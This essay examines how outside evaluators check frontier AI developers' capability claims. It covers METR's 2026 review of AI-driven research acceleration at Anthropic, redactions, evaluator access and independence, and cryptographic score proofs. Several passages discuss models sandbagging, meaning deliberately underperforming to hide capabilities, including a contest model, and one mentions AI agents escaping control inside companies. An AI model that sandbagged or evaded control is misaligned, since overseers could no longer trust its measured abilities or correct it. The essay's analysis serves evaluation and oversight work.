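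Training on the test tasks could lower the chance of missing a hidden capability, but developers have a commercial reason to avoid the method, since the result could put a model over a threshold they want to stay below. Testers keep the best score, so the training can leave a reassuring result unchanged or make it worse. It will also sometimes make an honest model look as if it had been hiding something.

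A disclosure rule could address this by requiring developers to state whether they trained the model on the test tasks and, if so, to give the scores before and after. They wouldn't have to explain the difference, since they may not be able to. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to guard against sandbagging, and the two scores would let the AI Office see whether they had seriously tried.

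## METR's review of Anthropic and what outside checks can settle

An outside evaluator can check whether a developer's public claims match its private evidence, though neither of them can prove that a model lacks an ability. METR did this kind of check at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR warned that extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly accelerates AI development.

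Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research as making two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was therefore making a negative claim, that it was below its own threshold.

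### Eleven weeks of records

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the review. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR was reviewing Anthropic's records, so it couldn't rerun the tests to find out whether a test was weak or a model was sandbagging.

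The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because the analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

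Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase and other changes 0.2.

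In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight, and rightly, since a researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information from METR's report. METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the report's findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

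Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

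This reason is plausible, because an exact account of what speeds up research is also advice on how to do it. But a company with embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and only METR could tell the difference. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Such reviews don't always involve cuts on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. That review covered a different subject, AI agents escaping control inside the companies, and its findings may have been less useful to competitors.

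| Claim | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models have improved | Benchmark scores, by running the tests | Very little |
| Progress sped up after October 2025 | The trend among released models | The scores of unreleased models |
| AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration | Some interview and poll results | METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic removed |
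| No major bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months | Almost nothing | METR's judgement, in which METR itself lacks confidence |

The second row matters most. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a lasting change relies on three internal models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own published estimate had been 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included these newer models.

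METR also admitted that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Reviewers with less access might have settled on one of the earlier views.

### From "not yet" to "met"

METR's second report that day dealt with the August claim. The public version of Anthropic's risk report said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

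The public sentence was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out Anthropic's own doubt, and the measurement was too uncertain to distinguish the two numbers. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the company seemed to have crossed it, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

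METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it found that the February edition of the same section didn't adequately support its conclusion. That edition relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

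Anthropic warned in a November 2 filing with the US securities regulator that it might be approaching the threshold, and in an amended version on November 10 it treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows either basis. METR's report came out between the two filings, but the timing doesn't prove the report changed Anthropic's mind, since METR and Anthropic were drawing on the same internal data.

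The November 10 filing also set a price range for Anthropic's shares, in a sale that could raise up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors can sue over a filing that omits a material risk, so a company's lawyers would usually rather disclose too much than too little. Some investors may also like to hear that a company's research is accelerating. But meeting the threshold brings obligations. Anthropic had planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development closely by the time it reached the threshold.

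Anthropic's forecasts are harder to check than its observations, because the forecasts concern models that nobody outside the company can use. If Anthropic met the threshold in November because of what it expected, the new statement also doesn't answer METR's question of whether the July models had already met it.

### What each kind of access can test

METR had extensive records but no unreleased models to test, whereas outside evaluators more often have a model to test and few records. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats access to the model, information about it and time separately, and an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another.

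A safety case like the one for the power company depends on five things: the list of threats, the choice of test, the elicitation, the threshold and how long the result will stay valid. Each kind of access helps with different ones.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can do | Links it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the public version | Try to get past the safeguards | None properly, though one success can disprove the whole claim |
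| Answers from a version without safeguards | Run its own tests with its own prompts and tools | Whether the score is below the threshold, and part of the elicitation |
| The right to retrain the model and examine its internal activity | Train it on the test tasks and look for sandbagging | The elicitation and, if the company will publish the weights, part of how long the result will last |
| Internal records | See every test, budget and failed run, and when the company set its thresholds | The choice of test, the threshold, and whether the published score is typical |

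None of these shows that the list of threats is complete, which depends on what the evaluator knows about weapons or hacking.

Smaller differences in access also matter. A limit on the number of questions can leave an evaluator with too few answers for a reliable result. An evaluator that can read the model's reasoning can often tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. If the evaluator can also see the probability the model gives each possible next word, it can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer, even one that would almost never appear in 100 attempts.

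Time is often the scarcest of the three. The UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Even 240 hours weren't enough for the auditors in the sandbagging contest.

Companies have some reason to be careful about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator that works with several developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another, and attackers may target it. METR's *Updates* page reports that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key METR used for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Other industries handle these risks with on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. These measures take staff time, but they cost a large AI company very little compared with training a model.

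### Who pays and who chooses

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money. However, AI companies give it free access to their models.

But METR does need the companies to give it access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether they let it in again. Anthropic invited METR, kept the right to redact the report, and halfway through the review dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion on that question, so readers can't infer much from the decision. But an evaluator with a legal right to the data could have finished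 the check.

Job prospects can also put pressure on reviewers. One member of the METR team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and asked a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work. Such conflicts will probably be common, because few people understand how these models are trained and the companies want to hire many of them.

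According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, that is evidence against the opposite worry, that a group founded to warn people about AI risk will tend to find some. METR also published an unwelcome finding about a company whose cooperation it needs. That is a good sign, although nobody outside can know what a less dependent evaluator would have written.

Legal audit duties, such as the one Illinois will impose from 2028, guarantee that some check takes place. They do less to make the auditor independent if the company still picks the auditor and can replace one it finds too strict. Having a public body appoint the evaluator and guarantee its access would remove most of the pressure to please the company, but the public body would need enough expertise to choose well.

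### Proving a score without revealing the model

Technology could replace some of the trust in evaluators. Two methods could let a developer prove that a particular model got a particular score while keeping the model secret. Both begin with a fingerprint of the model's weights, like the fingerprints Anthropic published for its software flaws.

The first uses attested hardware. The test runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to look inside. The developer loads the encrypted weights into it, and the evaluator loads the encrypted test questions. The chip takes fingerprints of everything loaded, runs the test, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. By checking the signature, the evaluator can confirm, for example, that the model with a particular fingerprint solved 12 of 50 challenges. The evaluator never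 sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions and so can't train the model on them. But both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and security researchers have found ways into several such chips.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The developer runs the test and then computes a proof that the fingerprinted model produced those answers. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the model, and a false result has almost no chance of passing. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it must cover every one of the enormous number of calculations the model performed. *Expanding External Access* says both methods must become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

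These methods can confirm that a model has a capability, for example that it wrote a working attack in a test environment, without the developer having to publish the attack.

When a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, the two methods prove only that the reported failures happened. They don't prove that the developer tried hard or that the fingerprinted model is its strongest. In the sandbagging contest, Cedar's low scores were genuine, so either method would have certified them.

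Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that the model has the capability, thinks the tests catch 60% of real capabilities, and suspects that a developer would falsify one bad result in four. After a clean report, the chance that the model has the capability is still 35%. Cryptographic proof that the score is genuine lowers it to 29%. If better elicitation also let the tests catch 95% of real capabilities, the chance would fall to 5%, so this reader gains far more from better elicitation than from better cryptography.

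The same tools might have reduced what readers had to take on trust in METR's review. Anthropic could in principle have kept its internal scores secret and proved that they gave an acceleration of 1.9. That proof would require much less computing than a proof about a whole model, but it would not show that the scores were entered correctly. It also couldn't replace METR's judgement, because much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

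### Warnings between rivals

Rival developers are the outsiders best able to understand such evidence, but they also have strong reasons to distrust it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. A company that slows down because a rival warns of danger gives up some of its own progress, so it will want to know whether the danger is real or the rival just wants time to catch up.

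An economic model from 2026 examines early warnings between rival labs. In the model, a lab that chooses which evidence to share has trouble making even a true warning believable, unless its rival can nearly verify the evidence for itself.

An example shows why "nearly" matters. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance of real danger. If the danger is real, the first lab will have alarming evidence to share. If it isn't, the lab can still find something alarming 80% of the time because it has run so many tests, and it would share that to slow the rival down. A warning then raises the rival's estimate only from 50% to 56%. If the rival could expose half of the misleading warnings, a warning that survived its checks would raise the estimate to 71%. A rival that would slow down only if it were 90% sure of the danger would have to be able to expose about 86% of misleading warnings.

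Anthropic's redactions suggest that it would be hard to give a competitor that much information. The company removed the evidence of what was speeding up its research because other developers could use it to speed up their own. But those developers would need that evidence to judge how serious the acceleration was. An evaluator like METR could examine both companies' evidence and tell each whether the other's warning was sound. Each company would then have to rely on METR's judgement, as the public did in November, with billions of dollars at stake if METR was wrong.
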